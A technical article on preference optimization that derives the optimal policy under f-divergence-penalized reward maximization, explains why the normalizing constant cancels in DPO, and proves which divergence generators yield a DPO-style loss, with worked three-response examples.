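# Closed-form optimal policies under f-divergence regularized reward maximization

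## Reward maximization with a divergence penalty, and the KL case that DPO solves

Developers of language models commonly finish training by fitting the model to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people chose. The standard formulation, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximizes a reward that scores answers, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is usually the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the optimal model an explicit formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turns this formula into a training loss (DPO) that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

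The KL divergence is one of a large family, the f-divergences, any of which could serve as the penalty. Only some of them still give an explicit formula and a simple loss.

### The objective

A prompt x is the text the model receives, and a response y is the text it returns. The policy π gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible response. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as a product over tokens (word pieces), each with its probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference policy π_ref is the starting model, frozen, usually the one that comes out of supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, the preferred one y_w and the rejected one y_l. Finally, a reward r(x, y) is a number that says how good a response is. For each prompt the problem is then

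maximize over π:  E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where D is some divergence and the penalty weight β > 0 sets how much a given departure from π_ref costs. Training averages this over prompts, but if π can be any distribution at all, each prompt is a separate problem.

Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward. But developers fit the reward model to human comparisons of responses sampled from something close to π_ref, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations and may be wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the main reason for the penalty, which keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. They add that the penalty preserves diversity by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

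### f-divergences, and what the names mean

Write u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) for the probability ratio of a response. Given a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the average of f(u) under the reference:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(u).

The average of u under π_ref is 1, so Jensen's inequality gives D_f ≥ f(1) = 0. If f is strictly convex around 1, the divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same. The formula assumes π_ref(y|x) > 0 wherever π(y|x) > 0, which holds for ordinary language models because their softmax output layer gives every response positive probability.

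The generator f determines how heavily each departure from π_ref is penalized. If π_ref gives two responses probability 0.5 each and π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 with f(u) = u log u and 0.51 with f(u) = −log u. If π instead gives them 1 and 0, the divergence rises only to log 2, about 0.69, with u log u, but becomes infinite with −log u.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, who first carried DPO over to this family, tabulate the common cases together with the slope f′, which does most of the work in everything that follows:

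| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Slope f′(u) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u |
| Alpha family | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α)) / α |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | log(2u/(1+u)) |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | ½ for u > 1, −½ for u < 1 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) |

(The Jensen–Shannon generator gives twice the divergence in its usual normalization. Constant factors of this kind only rescale β.)

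Papers disagree about which divergence to call reverse KL. Here, as in Wang and colleagues, reverse KL means KL(π‖π_ref), with generator u log u, and forward KL means KL(π_ref‖π), with generator −log u. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) uses the same names, with a target distribution in place of π_ref. But *Optimum Achievable Rates in Two Random Number Generation Problems with f-Divergences* (2024), an information theory paper, lists u log u as KL and −log u as reverse KL, and so does the table in *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues and Han and colleagues both present DPO as the reverse KL case, but they use opposite generators, applied to different pairs of distributions, so it is safer to compare generators than names.

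The convention for α also varies between papers. In the table above, α = 0 is reverse KL (as a limit), α = 1 is forward KL, and extending the formula to α = −1 gives half the chi-squared divergence. *Optimum Achievable Rates in Two Random Number Generation Problems with f-Divergences* has u^α where the table has u^(1−α), so its α corresponds to the table's 1 − α. The Alpha-divergence in *On f-Divergences* (2018) also follows the u^α pattern, which puts half the chi-squared divergence at α = 2.

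A generator isn't unique either. Add c(u − 1) to f, for any constant c, and the divergence changes by

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · c(u − 1) = c (Σ_y π(y|x) − Σ_y π_ref(y|x)) = c(1 − 1) = 0.

The new function is still convex and still zero at u = 1, but its slope changes from f′ to f′ + c. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) notes that different functions can give the same divergence, and it lists two generators for chi-squared, (u − 1)² and u² − 1, which differ by 2(u − 1). The change in slope explains a small mismatch in the table, where reverse KL has slope log u + 1 although the slope of the alpha family tends to log u as α goes to 0. Both slopes belong to the same divergence. Only differences such as f′(u_w) − f′(u_l) are properties of the divergence itself, and a loss on pairs of answers depends only on these differences.

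### From rewards to preferences

Human comparisons don't come with numerical rewards, so some assumption has to connect the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a reward difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Wang and colleagues mention that the formula arises if a labeler perceives each reward with independent noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks the larger value. The difference of two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is σ.

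In ordinary RLHF, developers first fit a reward model by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the preference pairs, then use it to train the policy. The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. No number of comparisons can therefore determine that amount.

### The reverse-KL optimum

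With reverse KL as the penalty, the objective for one prompt is E_π[r − β log(π/π_ref)]. Since r = β log e^(r/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = −β E_π[ log( π / (π_ref e^(r/β)) ) ].

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence between π and π_ref e^(r/β), except that π_ref e^(r/β) doesn't sum to one. Call its sum Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β), and define

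π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

This is a proper distribution as long as Z(x) is finite, and the objective becomes −β KL(π‖π⋆) + β log Z(x). The last term doesn't depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is zero when π = π⋆ and positive otherwise, so π⋆ is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix and credit the formula to earlier work on reinforcement learning.

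In words, the best policy is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Here is a made-up case with three responses and β = 1:

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref · e^r | π⋆ | u | log u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.358 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | 0.973 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 2.645 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing it by Z gives π⋆. With β = 10, the optimum would be (0.465, 0.308, 0.227), which is close to the reference. With β = 0.1, response C would get more than 99.99% of the probability. Errors in the reward do the most damage when β is this small.

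Z is trivial to compute for three responses, but for a language model the sum runs over every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 responses of length 20, and the known ways of estimating Z by sampling take a lot of computation. The formula was therefore hard to use for a long time.

### How DPO gets rid of Z

DPO runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

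r(x, y) = β log u + β log Z(x).

The table confirms it: log Z is 1.027, and adding that to the last column returns the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The unknown term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log u_w + β log Z(x) − β log u_l − β log Z(x) = β log u_w − β log u_l.

Put the trainable policy in the place of π⋆, take the negative log-likelihood of the observed preference, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

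−log σ(β log u_w − β log u_l).

The DPO loss for a preference pair requires only four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. The quantity β log u acts as a reward and is called the implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as β log u doesn't restrict which rewards the method can express. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards induce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. If π_ref is positive everywhere, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log u, the one for which Z(x) = 1. The cancellation also extends from pairs to full rankings of several answers under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry.

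A gradient step on this loss raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), scaling both by β σ(β log u_l − β log u_w). This weight is close to β when the implicit reward of y_l is far above that of y_w, and close to zero when it is far below. According to Rafailov and colleagues, training without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

The DPO experiments suggest that the loss optimizes the objective it was derived from. In a sentiment task on film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, 22 training runs across the methods showed DPO reaching more reward at a given KL from the reference than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The largest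 models had 6 billion parameters, so this is evidence about small models. The sentiment comparison also measures distance in reverse KL, so it doesn't show whether reverse KL was the right penalty.

### Penalizing with an f-divergence is not matching a target with one

Two other methods with similar names solve a different problem. The f-DPG method of Go and colleagues minimizes D_f(π‖p) for a chosen target distribution p. If the model can represent p, then p is the minimizer for every f that is strictly convex at 1, and the choice of f affects only the course of training. If the model can't represent p, the choice of f also affects the result. Han and colleagues use the KL-optimal π⋆ as the target, but their simplified loss for preference pairs is an approximation that doesn't preserve the original optimum in general, according to *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data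 Distribution* (2025). When f defines the penalty instead, changing f changes the optimal policy. In the three-response example with β = 1, switching from reverse to forward KL changes the optimal policy from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to about (0.212, 0.222, 0.566). For reverse KL, maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π⋆), so the two problems coincide when the target is π⋆.

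### What made the cancellation work?

A logarithmic slope lets Z cancel when we subtract the rewards of two responses. In the KL optimum, Z multiplies the probability ratio u, and log(uZ) = log u + log Z turns that factor into a shift that both responses share. Few other slopes have this property. With the forward-KL slope, −1/(uZ), Z remains as a factor after subtraction. Wang and colleagues met this obstacle when they first wrote the optimum for a general f with a multiplicative Z, then overcame it for a class of divergences by examining the optimality conditions more closely.

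The DPO construction may not need the logarithm, since a normalizing constant could enter the formula in some other way and still cancel. It may instead need the exponential's property of never being zero. Because of this property, the KL optimum gives every response some probability, and each reward can be recovered from its ratio u up to the shared constant. If some other penalty made it optimal to give a response zero probability, u = 0 might no longer be enough to determine how bad that response was. Which of these properties does DPO need, and which f-divergences have it once f′ replaces the logarithm?

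## Deriving the optimal policy for a general f-divergence

For a general f, the normalizing constant enters the optimal policy as a number subtracted from every reward. To see where it comes from, fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The problem is then

maximize over π:  Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),
subject to Σ_y π(y) = 1 and π(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

The unknowns are the probabilities π(y), one for each response y. We assume that f is differentiable, that π_ref(y) is positive for every y, and that the number of responses is finite. Capping the length of responses guarantees the last condition.

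### The Lagrangian and its four conditions

Lagrange's method handles constraints by adding one term per constraint to the objective, each with an unknown coefficient called a multiplier:

L = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ (Σ_y π(y) − 1) + Σ_y μ(y) π(y).

The multiplier λ belongs to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. There is one such requirement per prompt, so in full notation it is λ(x). The multiplier μ(y) belongs to the requirement that π(y) not be negative, so there are as many of these as there are responses. (Wang and colleagues write α(y) for μ(y), which has nothing to do with the α of the alpha family.)

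An optimal policy and its multipliers satisfy the four Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange's method to inequality constraints.

1. Stationarity: the derivative of L with respect to each π(y) is zero. The derivative of π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is just f′(u), because the π_ref(y) in front cancels the 1/π_ref(y) from the chain rule. So r(y) − β f′(u) − λ + μ(y) = 0 for every y.
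2. Primal feasibility: the policy obeys the original constraints, so its probabilities sum to one and none is negative.
3. Dual feasibility: μ(y) ≥ 0 for every y. The sign matters because the constraint works in one direction only. It can hold a probability up at zero, but it never pushes a positive probability down.
4. Complementary slackness: μ(y) π(y) = 0 for every y. If a response has positive probability, its constraint isn't binding and μ(y) is zero.

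The net gain per unit of probability from making response y slightly more likely is r(y) − β f′(u), the reward minus the extra penalty. The first and fourth conditions imply that this net gain equals λ for every response with positive probability. If two such responses had different net gains, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the objective. A response with zero probability has net gain λ − μ(y), which is at most λ, so moving probability to it wouldn't help.

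The reverse-KL example has three responses, A, B and C, with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. The slope of u log u is log u + 1, so at the reference policy, where every u is 1, the net gains are −1, 0 and 1. Moving 0.01 of probability from A to C raises the objective by about 0.02. At the optimum, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), all three net gains are 0.027, so moving probability between responses no longer raises the objective.

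### The formula, and the number it leaves open

If f′ has an inverse, the stationarity condition can be solved for the ratio u, and multiplying by π_ref gives the policy:

π(y) = π_ref(y) (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ + μ(y)) / β ).

The value of λ follows from the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

Σ_y π_ref(y) (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ + μ(y)) / β ) = 1.

The first formula still contains the unknown λ inside the inverse, so for a general f the policy is in closed form only up to one number per prompt. Wang and colleagues remark in their proof that the equation for λ is likely to be nonlinear and may need numerical methods.

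Suppose every μ(y) is zero, as it is for both KL penalties because f′(u) → −∞ as u → 0. Since f is convex and f′ is invertible, (f′)⁻¹ is increasing, so raising λ lowers every term of the sum. The sum therefore equals 1 for at most one value of λ.

Different generators of the same divergence can give different values of λ, but they give the same policy. Adding c(u − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged but raises the slope by c, and λ falls by βc to compensate. In the example above, λ is 0.027 with the slope log u + 1 and 1.027, which is log Z, with the slope log u.

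For reverse KL, the inverse of log u + 1 is e^(s−1), and an exponential turns subtraction into division:

π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) · e^(−λ/β − 1).

The last factor is the same for every response, so it must be 1/Z, and λ = β log Z − β. This recovers the familiar formula.

Reverse KL is the only f-divergence that allows this step. Let h = (f′)⁻¹. For λ to come out as a factor, we need h(s − t) = g(t) h(s) for some function g and all s and t. Differentiating both sides with respect to s and dividing by the original equation shows that h′/h has the same value at s − t as at s, so it is constant and h is an exponential. Then f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, and f must be a positive multiple of u log u plus a term c(u − 1). The multiple only rescales β and the extra term doesn't affect the divergence, so the penalty is reverse KL.

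### The same example with forward KL

With forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u and (f′)⁻¹(s) = −1/s, for negative s. With β = 1 the ratio is u = 1/(λ − r), and λ solves

0.5/λ + 0.3/(λ − 1) + 0.2/(λ − 2) = 1.

Every ratio has to be positive, so λ must be larger than the highest reward, 2. As λ rises from 2 towards infinity, the left-hand side falls from infinity towards zero, so it passes through 1 exactly once. Clearing the fractions gives the cubic λ³ − 4λ² + 4.3λ − 1 = 0, with roots of about 0.320, 1.326 and 2.353. The two smaller roots also make the "probabilities" sum to one, but some of them come out negative. With λ ≈ 2.353 the solution is:

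| Response | π_ref | r | λ − r | u = 1/(λ − r) | π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 2.353 | 0.425 | 0.212 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1.353 | 0.739 | 0.222 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.353 | 2.829 | 0.566 |

Compared with the reverse-KL optimum of (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), forward KL gives more probability to the worst and best responses and less to the middle one. This is because the inverse makes the ratio fall exponentially as the reward falls under reverse KL, but only like 1/(λ − r) under forward KL. The difference becomes large for very bad responses. If a fourth response had a reward of −10 and a reference probability too small to affect λ or Z, reverse KL would cut its probability to about 0.000016 of the reference value, and forward KL to about 0.08.

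A large penalty weight mostly removes these differences. With β = 10, reverse KL gives (0.465, 0.308, 0.227) and forward KL gives (0.465, 0.307, 0.228). Both generators have second derivative 1 at u = 1, so when u is close to 1, both formulas reduce to roughly u = 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the average reward under π_ref. The choice of f therefore matters most when the policy moves far from the reference.

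### Why a factor 1/Z gives the wrong policy

The first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, from September 2023, contains two formulas for the optimum. One is the additive formula above. Shortly before it, they print this one for a general f:

π(y) = π_ref(y) (f′)⁻¹( r(y)/β ) / Z.

This formula comes from solving the stationarity condition without the multipliers and then rescaling the result to sum to one. As shown above, rescaling can replace λ only if the inverse is an exponential.

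Adding the same constant c to the reward of every response exposes the problem. The probabilities of any policy sum to one, so the objective rises by c for all policies and the optimal policy doesn't change. The additive formula gives the same policy as before because λ also rises by c, which leaves r − λ unchanged. The 1/Z formula has no term that offsets the shift.

With forward KL and the rewards (0, 1, 2), the 1/Z formula requires −1/0 for response A, which is undefined, and gives negative ratios for the other two responses. If we lower all the rewards by 3, the formula gives a policy, but lowering them by 4 instead gives a different policy. The table below evaluates these policies using the original rewards and a forward-KL penalty with β = 1.

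| Policy | Probabilities of A, B and C | Reward minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive formula | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) | 1.043 |
| Reverse-KL optimum, for comparison | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.023 |
| 1/Z formula, rewards lowered by 3 | (0.323, 0.290, 0.387) | 0.968 |
| 1/Z formula, rewards lowered by 4 | (0.385, 0.308, 0.308) | 0.886 |
| Reference | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | 0.700 |

Both answers from the 1/Z formula do worse than the policy that is optimal for a different penalty. Lowering the rewards further brings the result closer to the reference, while lowering them by barely more than 2 puts almost all the probability on C. The formula gives the right answer if we lower the rewards by 2.353, which makes Z = 1, but that number is λ, so we'd have to solve the original equation first to find it.

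This would be a serious defect in preference learning, because comparisons don't determine the constant. The 1/Z formula could therefore give different policies for two equally good reward models.

The slip doesn't carry over into the f-DPO loss. Wang and colleagues derive the loss from the additive formula, which they solve for the reward:

r(y) = β f′(u) + λ − μ(y).

The factor Z that didn't cancel came from the incorrect formula. In the correct formula, λ is an additive term shared by both responses for every differentiable f, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Unlike λ, μ(y) can differ between the two responses.

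### Why a solution of the conditions is the best policy

The objective J(π) is concave because the reward term is linear in π and each subtracted penalty term is convex. A point that satisfies the first-order conditions is therefore a global maximum, whereas for a general objective it could be only a local maximum or a saddle point.

 Suppose π° satisfies the four conditions, with ratios u°, and let π be any other policy. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

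J(π) ≤ J(π°) + Σ_y (r(y) − β f′(u°)) (π(y) − π°(y)).

By stationarity, the first bracket equals λ − μ(y). The λ part contributes λ(1 − 1) = 0, because both policies sum to one. The μ part contributes −Σ_y μ(y) π(y) + Σ_y μ(y) π°(y), and complementary slackness makes the second of these sums zero. What remains is

J(π) ≤ J(π°) − Σ_y μ(y) π(y) ≤ J(π°),

where the last step holds because neither μ(y) nor π(y) is ever negative. So no policy beats π°.

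If f is strictly convex, the tangent inequality is strict whenever π differs from π°, so the optimum is unique. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) similarly uses strict concavity of the objective to establish a unique optimum for a KL penalty with an added constraint on expected reward. If f is linear on an interval, the inequality can hold with equality, and several policies may be optimal.

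### Earlier statements of the formula

The additive formula is older than DPO. Belousov and Peters derived it in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) for reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its policy in steps and is penalized for moving away from the previous policy. Their version has estimated action values in place of r, the old policy in place of π_ref, and both multipliers inside the inverse. They write the inverse as the derivative of the convex conjugate of f, which is the same function. They trace the general idea of f-divergence penalties to Teboulle (1992).

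Belousov and Peters find λ explicitly for two divergences. For reverse KL (which they call KL), the inverse of f′ is an exponential. For half the chi-squared divergence, f′(u) = u − 1, so the inverse is a straight line, and λ is the average reward under the old policy, provided that no probability reaches zero. In the three-response example with β = 1, the chi-squared case gives λ = 0.7 and the policy (0.15, 0.39, 0.46). They solve the problem numerically for the other members of the alpha family.

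They also show that familiar rules for choosing actions are special cases. Reverse KL gives the softmax rule. In the notation used here, a large positive α gives approximately the ε-greedy rule, in which the best action gets probability 1 − ε and the others share the rest equally. A very negative α gives zero probability to the worst actions and equal probability to the rest.

In statistics, the same formula describes a distribution over models instead of responses. In *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026) minimize the average loss on a dataset plus an f-divergence from a reference distribution. A loss is a negative reward, so their solution has −(β + loss)/λ inside the inverse. Their λ is the penalty weight and their β is the normalizing constant, the reverse of the notation here. They prove that the solution is unique if f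 is strictly convex and differentiable and some value of the normalizing constant makes every density ratio positive and the total probability equal to one. The theorem covers both finite and continuous sets of models.

Two results from Daunas and colleagues also apply to policies. First, replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence gives the same unique solution if the limit equals the divergence of the penalized solution, except when the loss is constant. Second, problems with different f-divergences can have the same solution after a suitable transformation of the loss. For instance, the forward-KL optimum (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) is also the reverse-KL optimum for the rewards (0, 0.553, 1.896). We therefore can't tell which rewards a policy maximizes unless we also know the penalty.

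*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states the formula for language models, again with λ(x) inside the inverse. The formula has no μ(y) because the paper covers only generators whose derivative f′ is invertible and undefined at zero.

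## When the normalizing constant cancels from the preference loss

A preference loss needs the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. From the previous section, each reward is

r(y) = β f′(u) + λ − μ(y),

so λ cancels from the difference and the positivity multipliers remain:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) − μ(y_w) + μ(y_l).

If both multipliers are zero, the reward difference depends only on the two probability ratios, which we can compute from the models. If one of them isn't zero, the ratios give the wrong difference.

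The size of the error follows from the stationarity condition. Write f′(0⁺) for the limit of f′(u) as u falls to 0. Latham and Moharrami give the optimum for any strictly convex f in two branches. If (r(y) − λ)/β is above f′(0⁺), the ratio is (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β), as before. Otherwise the ratio is zero, which can only happen if f′(0⁺) is finite. In that case, setting u = 0 in the stationarity condition gives

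μ(y) = λ + β f′(0⁺) − r(y).

Lowering the reward of a response with zero probability by any amount raises its multiplier by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged, so we can't determine from the policy how bad the response is.

### The theorem of Wang and colleagues, and the f-DPO loss

Wang and colleagues give conditions under which every multiplier is zero. Their Theorem 1 assumes that π_ref(y|x) is positive for every response, that f′ is invertible, and that 0 is not in the domain of f′. Then the reward has the form

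r(x, y) = β f′(π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + constant,

where π⋆ is the optimal policy and the constant depends on the prompt but not on the response.

The stationarity condition contains f′(u), where u = π(y)/π_ref(y). Because f′(u) is undefined at u = 0, any policy that satisfies the condition has u > 0 for every response. Since π_ref(y) is positive, π(y) is positive as well. Complementary slackness, μ(y) π(y) = 0, then implies μ(y) = 0, so the stationarity condition reduces to r(y) = β f′(u) + λ.

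Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l is therefore σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l)). The same steps as in DPO then give the f-DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l)).

For reverse KL, the preference loss is the DPO loss, because the 1 in f′(u) = log u + 1 cancels. For forward KL, it is −log σ(β/u_l − β/u_w). The forward-KL example from the previous section, with rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, had the ratios (0.425, 0.739, 2.829). At these ratios, the slopes f′(u) = −1/u are −2.353, −1.353 and −0.353. Adding λ = 2.353 returns the rewards, but the slopes already differ by the same amounts as the rewards.

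The f-DPO loss requires the same four log-probabilities per pair as the DPO loss, but the choice of f changes the gradient. The derivative of f′(u) with respect to log π(y|x) is u f″(u), which equals 1 for reverse KL and 1/u for forward KL. With forward KL, a response whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value gets ten times the weight in the gradient of a response still at its reference value.

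### What "0 not in the domain" has to mean

The proof above has a gap. It assumes that the optimal policy satisfies the stationarity condition, but that condition is undefined at u = 0 if f′(0) doesn't exist. The optimum can still be at a point where f has no derivative. For example, the total variation generator, ½ abs(u − 1), has no derivative at u = 1, but if all responses have the same reward, the optimal policy is the reference policy, so every ratio is 1.

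The domain of a function is also partly a matter of convention. We could define (u − 1)² only for u > 0, which would exclude 0 from the domain of its derivative, but the chi-squared penalty can still make it optimal to give a response zero probability. Wang and colleagues list chi-squared as failing their condition, so the condition must depend on more than where we choose to define f. At one point they write it with the domain of f instead of the domain of f′. That version would exclude reverse KL, because u log u is conventionally defined as 0 at u = 0.

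For a convex f, the slope f′(u) never decreases as u rises, so as u falls to 0 it either approaches a finite limit or falls to −∞. If the limit is finite, f has an ordinary one-sided slope at 0. The theorem relies on the other case, f′(u) → −∞.

*A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the two versions as alternatives in an earlier theorem of the same kind. There, an agent receives a bonus for spreading its probability over actions, and an optimal policy is sparse if it gives some actions zero probability. By the theorem, the optimal policy isn't sparse if the derivative of the bonus tends to infinity at zero, "or" if zero lies outside the derivative's domain. (The limit is +∞ because the regularizer is a bonus. For Shannon entropy the derivative is −log x − 1.)

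An infinite slope means that the first sliver of probability reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate, so it's worth giving to any response, however bad. Take two responses with reference probability 0.5 each, rewards 10 and 0, and a reverse-KL penalty with β = 1. Start from the policy that always returns the good response and move some probability to the bad one:

| Probability moved | Change in reward | Change in penalty | Change in objective |
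| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | −0.01000 | −0.00791 | −0.00209 |
| 0.0001 | −0.00100 | −0.00102 | +0.00002 |
| 0.00001 | −0.00010 | −0.00013 | +0.00003 |

Moving 0.001 lowers the reward by more than it lowers the penalty, but moving any amount below about 0.00012 raises the objective. The best amount is about 0.000045. With a reward gap of 20 instead of 10, the best amount would be about 0.000000002, still above zero.

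The general two-response case shows what a finite slope changes. Let the rewards be R and 0, again with reference probabilities of 0.5. All the probability is on the good response, so its ratio is 2, and moving the first sliver changes the objective at the rate

−R + β (f′(2) − f′(0⁺)).

If f′(0⁺) is −∞, this rate is positive for every R. If f′(0⁺) is finite, the rate is negative once R is large enough, and if f is also convex, the optimal policy then gives the bad response zero probability.

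### The exact condition

The theorem of Wang and colleagues gives sufficient conditions. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) found a necessary and sufficient condition. They call a generator f DPO-inducing if substituting any optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model yields the f-DPO loss. They assume that f is continuous for u ≥ 0 and continuously differentiable for u > 0, but not that it is convex.

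A generator is DPO-inducing exactly when every optimal policy gives every response positive probability, for all rewards, all positive reference policies and all β > 0.

Suppose first that every optimum is positive. The net gains of y_w and y_l are then equal, or moving probability between them would raise the objective:

r(y_w) − β f′(u_w) = r(y_l) − β f′(u_l).

Rearranging gives the reward difference that the f-DPO loss uses. This argument needs neither multipliers nor an inverse of f′, and it also works for nonconvex generators.

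If some optimal policy gives y_l zero probability, the reward difference cannot be expressed in terms of that policy, as Pipano and colleagues observe. Lowering the reward of y_l doesn't change this policy's objective, since the policy never returns y_l, and the objective of every other policy falls or stays the same. The policy therefore remains optimal while the reward difference changes, so no formula in u_w and u_l can be right for all of these rewards.

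It remains to find out which generators keep every optimum positive. The answer depends on the value of f at zero:

- If f(0) = ∞, f is DPO-inducing.
- If f(0) is finite, f is DPO-inducing exactly when the ratio (f(t) − f(0))/t has no lower bound near t = 0. In other words, for every number M, however negative, there are arbitrarily small t > 0 at which the ratio is below M.

The ratio is the slope of the line joining the graph's points at 0 and t. For reverse KL it equals log t, which has no lower bound. It falls slowly as t approaches 0 (about −7 at t = 0.001 and −14 at t = 0.000001), but the condition doesn't depend on how fast it falls. For (u − 1)² the ratio is t − 2, which never goes below −2.

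If f′ has a limit at zero, finite or infinite, then in both cases f is DPO-inducing if and only if f′(0⁺) = −∞. When f(0) is finite, this holds because the slope of the line from (0, f(0)) to (t, f(t)) equals f′ at some point between 0 and t, so both have the same limit as t falls to 0. When f(0) is infinite, f′ cannot have a lower bound near 0, because f could not then rise to infinity there, so its limit must be −∞. The limit always exists for a convex f, so this test applies to every differentiable convex generator.

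### Proof by moving probability

The case f(0) = ∞ is immediate. A policy that gives some response zero probability has an infinite penalty, so it can't be optimal.

Let f(0) be finite and suppose the ratio has no lower bound near zero. Take any policy that gives response i zero probability, and pick a response j with positive probability. Move a small amount ε from j to i, and write t = ε/π_ref(i) for the new ratio of i. Divided by ε, the change in the objective is

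r(i) − r(j) − β (f(t) − f(0))/t + β s,

where s is the average slope of f over the short interval through which the ratio of j falls. As ε shrinks, s approaches f′(u_j), which is an ordinary finite number because u_j > 0. The rewards are fixed. The remaining term, −β (f(t) − f(0))/t, exceeds any bound for suitable small t, so some transfer improves the policy, and the policy wasn't optimal.

To make this precise, take ε small enough that s > f′(u_j) − 1, and choose t so that the ratio is below M = f′(u_j) + (r(i) − r(j))/β − 2. The gain from the transfer is then greater than βε. (Pipano and colleagues print r(j) − r(i) in their formula for M, a sign slip that doesn't affect the result.)

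For the other direction, suppose the ratio has a lower bound near zero. We need only one problem in which the optimal policy gives some response zero probability. Let π_ref be uniform over n ≥ 2 responses, and give response 1 a large reward R and the others a reward of 0. Since f is continuous, the ratio has a lower bound m on the range 0 < t ≤ n, which covers every positive value that π/π_ref can take. Let D be the largest slope of f between 1 and n.

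Consider any policy that gives some probability to a response other than response 1. If response 1 has less than 1/n, some other response has more than 1/n. Swapping their probabilities leaves the penalty unchanged, because the reference is uniform, and raises the reward, so the policy isn't optimal. If response 1 has at least 1/n, pick another response i with positive probability and move all of its probability to response 1. Per unit of probability moved, the objective rises by at least

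R + β m − β D.

The term β m is a lower bound on the change from removing all probability from response i, and β D is an upper bound on the extra penalty for response 1. If R ≥ max{1, β(D − m) + 1}, the total is at least 1, so this policy isn't optimal either. The only optimum puts all its probability on response 1, and f is not DPO-inducing.

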